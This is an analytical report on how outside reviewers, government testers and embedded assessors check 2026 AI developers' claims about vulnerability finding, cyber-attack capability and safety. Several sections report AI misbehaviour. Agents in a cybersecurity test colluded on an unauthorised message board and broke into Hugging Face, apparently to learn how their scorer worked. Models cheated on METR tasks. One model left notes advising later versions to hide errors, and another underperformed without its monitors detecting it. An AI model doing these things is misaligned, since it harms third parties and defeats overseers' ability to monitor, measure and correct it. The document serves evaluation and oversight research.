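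The outside firms use different people and reproduce each flaw themselves, but Anthropic pays them. If they see the model's severity rating before choosing their own, that could also bias them towards agreeing with it. Maintainers are more independent of Anthropic, but they have an interest in lower ratings, which make their software look safer.

### The May 2026 counts

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives results for the reports that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic (2026) gave the totals for all severities on a public dashboard the same day.

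| | All reports | Rated high or critical by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | not given | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Reviewers changed the model's severity ratings more often than they rejected the flaws. Of the 1,752 reports rated high or critical, they found 165 invalid. They accepted another 493 as real but did not confirm them as high or critical.

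"Valid" is also a fairly generous category. It includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

By May, the model had scanned more than 1,000 projects, according to Anthropic's update. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to the maintainers of 281 projects, according to the dashboard quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), so most of the scanned projects had not yet received a report. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) misreads 281 as the number of projects scanned.

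### Why 89% became 62%

In April, Carlini and colleagues cited a manual review of 198 reports as evidence that the model's severity ratings were reliable. The contractors who did the review chose the same severity level as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. Six weeks later, only 62.4% of the reviewed reports that the model had rated high or critical had kept a rating in that range.

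The April and May figures measure different things, but the difference in definitions alone does not explain the gap. Invalid reports count against the May figure and may not have counted against the April one. Excluding them raises the May figure to 69%. But the May measure is more lenient about severity, because a flaw downgraded from critical to high still counts as confirmed. If the model had rated all 198 April reports high or critical, at least 89% of them would have passed the May test.

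A later comparison suggests that selection raises agreement between the model's severity ratings and the firms'. On its dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) compares the two sets of ratings for 1,868 flaws and again finds exact agreement in 88%. All of these flaws come from its disclosure ledger, a public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to reporting high and critical flaws, so a flaw that a firm has downgraded is less likely to be on the list. Of the flaws in this comparison that the model rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical, compared with 69% of the valid ones in May. The 198 reports in April may have gone through a similar selection, but the sources don't show whether they did.

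Overall agreement also hides how often the firms confirmed the model's critical ratings, because more than half of the 1,868 flaws are ones that both the model and the firm rated high. Of the 302 flaws that the model rated critical, the firms kept 170 (56%) at that level.

### What the reviewed reports support

Anthropic projected in May that the model had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source software. It applied the 62.4% confirmation rate to all 6,202 reports that the model had rated high or critical. This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed reports were about as likely to be correct as the 1,752 that reviewers had chosen to check.

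Reviewers concentrated on reports that the model rated high or critical, which made up about 92% of those they had examined but only 27% of the total. This was a sensible way to protect users, but reviewers may also have been selective within that group. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sends the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers. According to Help Net Security, the software security company Echo also warns that the reviewed reports were unlikely to be a random sample and that their accuracy may reflect only the best candidates.

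Reviewers had confirmed that 1,094 of the 6,202 reports were serious. Another 4,450 had not been reviewed, so the total could be anywhere from 1,094, if none of those were serious, to 5,544, if all of them were.

| Share of the 4,450 unreviewed reports that are serious | Total serious flaws |
|---|---|
| None | 1,094 |
| Half the reviewed rate (31%) | about 2,500 |
| The reviewed rate (62%) | about 3,900 |
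| All | 5,544 |

Neither extreme is likely. Selection probably makes 3,900 too high, but it is hard to say by how much. Later reviews are evidence against the worst case for the backlog. Firms examined about 4,500 more reports between May and November and found roughly 96% of them valid. If reviewers had picked the best candidates first, that share should have fallen. But the November totals include other Claude models, and reviewers still chose what to examine. The rise in validity also doesn't show whether the model's severity ratings were accurate.

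A random sample would answer the question much more directly. Suppose reviewers draw n of the 4,450 reports by lottery and find that a share p are serious. The estimated total is

1,094 + 4,450 × p

with a 95% margin of error of about

4,450 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 50 of 100 sampled reports were serious, the estimate would be about 3,320, give or take 440. That range of about 880 is much narrower than the original range of 4,450. If 200 of 400 were serious, the margin would fall to about 220. Reviewers had completed more than four times as many reviews by May as the larger sample would require.

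Reviewers would have to finish every report in the sample, because setting aside the ones that are hard to reproduce would bring back the selection problem. Reviewing the sample would also take time away from reports that look more urgent. Anthropic could limit this by choosing one report in ten at random and the rest by apparent severity.

The upper limit of 5,544 covers only flaws that the model rated high or critical, and the model sometimes rates serious flaws too low. In the November comparison, firms raised 38 of 438 medium or low ratings to high or critical. If even 5% of the 16,817 lower-rated reports in May were serious, the upper limit would rise by about 840.

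### The evidence for the model's ability

Although the total is uncertain, even the minimum of 1,094 confirmed high or critical flaws is strong evidence that the model can find such flaws at scale. The flaws were in real programs, and people reproduced them. Most critics dispute how serious the flaws are, or whether Mythos Preview is much better than its competitors. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

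Companies that searched their own software provide further evidence. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. These companies are good judges of reported flaws because they know their own code, but they are also Anthropic's partners. The UK government's tests of the model in simulated networks provide separate evidence.

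Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. Some of the increase probably comes from other AI tools and from companies searching harder after the announcement.

The partners' totals have since grown much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. Like the May projection, this one may be too high, because the partners who answered may have found more flaws than those who did not. This time, each partner also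 verified its own findings.

### Downgrades after publication

Echo's analysis covers the end of the process. It compares the model's ratings with those of the maintainers and independent scorers for 27 flaws whose CVE entries were public by late May.

| Severity | Model's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Human reviewers confirmed only one of the model's eight critical ratings. Their ratings differed from the model's for 14 flaws. The model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated the severity of one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq.

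Echo sells software security, so it benefits from the message that companies need more than a model that finds flaws. Its sample is also small, and flaws that maintainers fix and publish early are not typical of all the flaws. With only eight cases, the share of critical ratings that are upheld could plausibly be as high as half. But the counts imply that 16 of the 23 flaws the model rated high or critical (70%) remained high or critical, almost the same as the 69% of valid flaws that reviewers had confirmed in May.

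The public ledger supports Echo on the direction of the error. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the flaws for which the ledger gives both the model's and the maintainers' ratings. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which also sells security products, but anyone can repeat the comparison from the ledger. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity complains that Anthropic does not publish the component scores behind each rating, so outsiders can't tell which part of the assessment went wrong.

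Garrity's other objection is weaker. Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the reviewed reports were valid because, in September, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws an entry when the flaw duplicates a known issue or when it edits the details and creates a new entry. A withdrawn entry may therefore describe a real flaw, and most of the flaws on the ledger had not yet been fixed.

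### What maintainers know that the code does not show

The severity of a flaw depends on what an attacker needs to exploit it and what they gain by doing so. Much of this can't be determined from the source code, because it depends on how people install the program, whom they trust with access, and which limits the maintainers have already accepted.

The model's severity rating can be much higher than the maintainers'. It rated the flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical because one customer's account could interfere with another's tasks. The maintainers scored it only 2.3 on the standard ten-point scale because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks the attacker knew about. MinIO's maintainers likewise pointed out that an attacker would need one of the system's most powerful credentials and could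 only read data.

Anthropic similarly explains the disagreements by noting that many projects have their own rules for rating severity, which the model does not have when it writes its report. An outside firm can find out more than the model, but the firm in MinIO's case still rated the flaw higher than the maintainers did. Anthropic's policy is generally to accept the maintainer's rating when the two disagree.

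Maintainers sometimes decide that a reported flaw is not a security problem. Curl is a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a post on lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, describes a Mythos scan in May that reported five "confirmed" security flaws in curl. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. Of the other four, three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

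Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. But curl is a hard test, because other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and few serious flaws were left to find. The result is a poor guide to what the model would find in a less closely examined program.

The success rate of a second batch depends heavily on whether ordinary bugs count. In November, Anthropic's automated OSS Scanner service sent curl 45 reports of security flaws without human review. It is unclear which Claude model produced them. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as security flaws, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

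Of the service's 45 reports, 41 (91%) therefore identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a security flaw. The second figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so most were already borderline.

### Reports sent without review

Some maintainers prefer to receive the model's reports immediately and check them themselves. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports at maintainers' request and 467 reviewed ones, so the outside firms had not checked about 71% of the reports that maintainers received. The model had rated only 175 of the 1,129 unreviewed reports high or critical.

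This arrangement can be reasonable, because maintainers know their program better than an outside firm does and skipping a stage gets the report to them sooner. But maintainers then have to reject false alarms themselves, and their conclusions do not enter the firms' accuracy figures. The dashboard counts a report as "acknowledged" once a maintainer has responded, even to say that the flaw isn't real, so the 1,451 acknowledgements in May can't be read as confirmations.

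In April, Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic might eventually have to relax human review, and promised to announce any change in advance. In May, Anthropic said that it sent unreviewed reports directly to maintainers who asked for them. By November, it described such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it did so.

### When discovery outruns validation

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
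|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Sent without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The number of unreviewed candidate flaws grew from about 21,000 in May to about 31,600 in November, even though reviewers examined more than twice as many candidates in that period as they had before it. The total number of candidates rose by about 2,800 a month, and the number reviewed rose by about 830 a month. The comparison is approximate because the November figures cover all Claude models. Anthropic has removed many duplicates from its count of reported flaws, which suggests that the number of candidates overstates the number of distinct flaws.

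Hiring more firms would not be enough, because the backlog would then build up with the maintainers. In May, maintainers had received only 467 of the 1,726 flaws that reviewers had judged valid, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one security report a day from all sources, four to five times the rate in 2024, and that he was spending nearly all his time on them. By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

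Because the queue is so long, the order of review matters as much as the accuracy of each report. Reviewers who start with the flaws the model rates critical will spend some of their time on minor flaws, like Temporal's, before they reach more serious ones.

Delay also makes validation less useful. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. An attacker could find the same flaws in the meantime, perhaps with another model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic considers such rediscovery increasingly likely. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will publish details after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, down from 90.

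The new deadlines may speed up fixes, but they start only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so they don't help with the thousands still waiting for review. They also increase the pressure on maintainers. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, and will include a suggested fix where it can. Those fixes need checking too. Curl's maintainers could use a few proposed fixes almost unchanged, but more often had to work out the solution themselves.

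## Outside testers re-examine developers' claims

Anthropic chose and paid the firms that first checked Claude Mythos Preview's reports of software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more independent of the developers. It builds its own simulated networks, on which it tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. By autumn, the two companies had also begun to give outside researchers access to internal records, which contain information that testing the finished model cannot provide.

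### The Last Ones

Many tests of hacking ability are puzzles in which the model looks for one flaw in one program. An AISI speaker explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles are often unrealistic and too simple for advanced models, and that they seldom include the monitoring that real defenders use. In a cyber range, the model must get through a whole network, where each step depends on earlier ones.

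Long sequences magnify small differences in reliability. If a model completes each of n steps with probability q and cannot retry, it finishes with probability qⁿ. With 32 steps, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes about 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98% finishes about 52% of the time. In practice models can retry steps, which weakens the effect, but it is still a reason to look at how far a model got as well as whether it finished.

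AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Security professionals need about 20 hours to complete it. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

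Anthropic had mainly claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. AISI tested a related ability, working through a network that already had weaknesses. It therefore concluded only that once someone has access to a small and poorly protected network, the model can attack it without further help.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview.

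Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the range but not to measure how often it does. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as large as the one between three and six successes would still occur about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, although it succeeded there only three times.

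### Zero Energy

The Last Ones contains deliberate weaknesses, so a model that completes it may still be unable to attack a network whose designers tried to avoid them. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and includes encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on individual computers and a separate workstation for administrators.

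The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to find one.

The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI tells it to take control of the research department's computers and gives it no further guidance.

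| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced these results on 1 December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

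If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on the range were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The range can now compare the two Astra models only by their time and cost. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI thinks the models can probably do more than these results show.

AISI had underestimated progress before. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that models released that spring exceeded the new trend too. Testers who take five months to build a range therefore risk finishing it after models can already solve it every time.

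### The easier starting position

A misconfigured router gave both Astra models a better starting position in Zero Energy than AISI intended. They could reach internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into a computer on the edge of the network, although they still had no passwords. AISI had missed the mistake in its own review of the range.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the test conditions, so the easier start alone does not explain the Astra models' success. The runs are strong evidence that these models can take over such a network from a foothold inside it, but the easier start makes the runs much weaker evidence that the models can get in from outside. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test both starting positions, which would measure the two abilities separately.

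Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond. It was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers had only the security updates available before September 2026. Some of these conditions helped the models, but others may have made the range harder than a real target, since companies' networks often contain old and neglected machines.

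The lack of defenders matters especially because the median runs took 15 and 43 hours, so a security team that noticed something in the first hour could have cut off the attack. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, or that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own.

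That is a reasonable judgement, but it goes beyond what AISI measured. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting. Testing on a range with defenders who respond would narrow the gap between test and real-world conditions more than testing on another undefended range.

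AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to public versions. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it does not show what the public can get it to do. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 requests to Astra still succeeded.

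### How far AISI confirmed the Critical rating

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical in cybersecurity, without saying how much human experts had guided GPT-6 Astra. No person guided the models in AISI's runs. The runs do not establish whether either model can attack "many" well-protected systems.

However, a model also meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests this much more directly. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's researchers concluded that their findings support the Critical rating for both models. That conclusion is sound if a small network with no security team counts as a well-protected target. Someone who thinks good protection includes active defenders could accept every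 result and still consider the rating unproven.

Another outside tester, Irregular, found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Irregular's difficulty level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both testers found that success rates rose, but by very different amounts. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. On Irregular's medium and hard tasks it roughly doubled, and GPT-6 Astra still failed most of them. A developer or government that relied only on Zero Energy could easily overestimate how reliable the model is on other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are imprecise.

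### Repeating the developer's test

As a government body, AISI has no commercial stake in Astra, and its range was a different test from those behind OpenAI's rating. Its evaluation was therefore independent in both institution and method, whereas an outsider who runs the developer's own test provides only institutional independence.

If a developer's automated grader accepts fluent attack plans that would not work, a government laboratory that runs the same tasks with the same grader will get the same inflated score. The repeat can show that the developer ran the test properly and reported it honestly, but not that the test measures the right thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a November post in which Anthropic similarly said that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Anthropic also recommends that developers document how they set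 up their tests so that others can reproduce the results. This is useful, but reproducing a result does not show that the test is valid.

When developers hire the same outside testing firm, their tests can share the same fault. Anthropic and OpenAI both used test environments from Irregular, and in the summer of 2026 both disclosed that models in supposedly closed tests had reached real organisations' systems. In one case, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario.

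Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs. The SC Media article recommends that testing contracts require a record of each run's configuration, so that a tester who later finds a mistake can tell which results it affected. Such a record would be equally useful for capability measurements. AISI could say how its router mistake affected Zero Energy, but a developer that finds a similar mistake after a year of tests may not know which safety decisions relied on the faulty runs.

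### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also pass a test by cheating. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that cheating made it very hard to tell how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

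Counting every such run as a failure gives the lowest estimate, and counting them all as successes gives the highest. Leaving them out will normally give something in between. The estimates differ so much because of how testers calculate a time horizon. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve that is approximately

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the chance of completing a task of length t, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When β is small, the curve is nearly flat, and a modest change in the success rate moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way.

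The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5, an earlier model, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 27 minutes, which implies that β is about 0.58. If Sol's curve were equally flat, the estimates of 11, 71 and 270 hours would correspond to success on about 50%, 75% and 87% of 11-hour tasks, so the horizon would grow 25-fold while the success rate less than doubled.

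The best estimate depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know how much work Sol has shown it can do honestly should use 11 hours, because a run in which it cheated doesn't demonstrate the skill being tested. But using that figure assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, and it may have cheated on some that it could have done properly. Leaving those runs out instead assumes that Sol would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, the resulting estimate will be too high.

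The highest estimate is the least useful measure of ordinary ability. Some of the cheating may still be evidence of a different dangerous capability, since a model that can get around a test's controls might get around other controls too. Testers should report this evidence separately instead of adding it to the software-task score.

An outside tester who looked only at final scores would have missed all of this. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, recommend examining everything an agent does during a run, because an agent with tools and a working computer environment has many ways to take a shortcut. This is expensive, partly because agents produce so much text and activity.

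### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The most serious case of this kind was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company concluded that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days later.

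METR and Redwood Research then investigated the agents' conduct, and METR published its findings on 26 August. The roughly 1,200 agents in the test were each supposed to work alone, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI first described the break-in as an attempt to cheat by obtaining the test's answers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* likewise describes the agents as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. But METR thought the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

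If agents are looking only for the answers, a developer can store the answers elsewhere. That won't be enough if the agents are trying to learn how the scorer works, because their search could extend to any system that might reveal this, including ones that hold no answers. Developers would then have to change what training rewards or improve containment.

METR had better evidence of motive than an outsider could have got by testing the same model again, because its investigators could read what the agents told each other as they worked and compare it with what they did. Hugging Face had separately recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own systems. A victim's records are a useful check on a developer's because the developer does not control them, but they mostly show what an attacker did, not why.

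The conclusion about motive remains less certain than the facts of the attack. The investigators had too much material for people to read, so they used other AI agents to search it for harmful actions. They acknowledged that these agents had limitations and biases. An AI searcher might overlook the same kinds of conduct as the models it examines. An agent's stated reason may also differ from the actual cause of its behaviour, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same reason, so the word "primarily" in METR's finding is an important qualification.

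The incident also provides some evidence about capability that Zero Energy does not, because Hugging Face is a real company and had not agreed to a test. But it was one unplanned event involving hundreds of agents, so it does not indicate how often a single agent's attack would succeed.

In July, before publishing its findings, METR described the questions that an investigation of this kind should answer and the access that outside investigators might need. Its approach includes reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training that may have encouraged the behaviour, most of which requires access that only the developer can provide.

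### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. They have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff can speak to them much as they would to a colleague. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

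Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories they agreed on in advance. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower levels:

- At the lowest, outside groups carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
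- At the middle level, groups receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute.

An approved review at the lowest level is weaker evidence than it may appear, even if the reviewers are excellent, because readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic has said it may give the group broader rights.

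The companies had wanted more control than METR's terms allow. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant influence over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Their fear of leaks has some basis, since details of how a company trains a model can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging its risks.

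### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four groups can receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Each group's access depends on its assessment.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can choose what to investigate within the agreed access. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi says this seems a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Help with debugging can make a model safer, but it does not provide an outside judgement of the developer's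 claims.

Apollo, a research organisation that studies deception by AI models, has the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will spend four months on the project. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes several restrictions on what they can examine.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about selected models and periods |
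| Staff | Employees can share most information | Apollo can suggest employees, but OpenAI chooses them |
| Withheld | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Information OpenAI considers impractical to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto, with redactions in narrow categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information, including supporting evidence |
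| Disagreement | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing a misunderstood remark as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true remark out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo can report the refusal, in which case readers would know that information is missing but not what it is.

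In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The terms of the agreements are narrower than that. thezvi praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the agreements, but argues that they do not keep Altman's promise.

In October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access. Letting a company choose whom assessors may interview is hard to reconcile with the proposal for private interviews. The company may leave out employees who know about a failure, and those it includes may speak less freely.

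### Trying to prove a claim false

Apollo proposes that assessors take specific claims from a developer and try to falsify them. Its work at OpenAI will examine four:

1. Training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning covertly working against its developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
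4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Testing these claims is better than asking whether a model is "safe", because specific evidence would count against each one. One clear attempt at subversion in OpenAI's records would refute the third claim, and a test in which Apollo got a model to subvert its developer would refute the second. Some evidence already counts against broad versions of the claims. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising later versions to hide errors from users. GPT-6 Astra could underperform when instructed to without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, which counts against the fourth claim if that claim covers this kind of deception.

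A failed attempt at falsification is only as informative as the search. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a claim is false, and d the chance that assessors would discover this if it were. When they find nothing, the probability that the claim is false becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a developer's claim has a 30% chance of being false and assessors would detect 80% of false claims, that chance falls to about 8% when they find no problem. If they would detect only 20%, it falls to about 26%. A developer that withholds records or chooses which staff the assessors can meet makes false claims harder to detect, so a favourable report is weaker evidence for the claim even if every sentence in the report is true.

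Assessors can estimate d by having someone plant examples of subversion in the records. The first claim would be particularly hard to test this way, because assessors would have to recognise when a reward that looks harmless encourages bad behaviour.

A developer might also agree to outside tests of only those claims it is confident will pass, so confirming them provides little evidence about any claims left out. The same method could test claims about dangerous capabilities, such as "this model cannot complete an attack on this kind of network without help", although OpenAI's first assessments do not cover these.

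### Access against distance

The main objection to METR's role at Anthropic is that the two organisations are too close, partly because of personal and financial ties. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. METR has also worked with Anthropic for years, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that AI companies have given it free computing credits and non-public access.

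None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its funding is now much larger than that early grant. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Under Anthropic's plans, nonprofit assessors would use their own money, so METR would not depend on the company for its budget, but it does depend on the company for access. It might reasonably worry that criticising Anthropic would lose it the next invitation, as might any assessor that a developer is free to choose.

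According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's conditions for outside assessors include financial and operational independence, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Examples of independence, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, are owning no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded assessor, does not fit these examples well, because Anthropic will pay directly for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they examine. By that standard, the objection to Accenture is stronger than the objection to METR.

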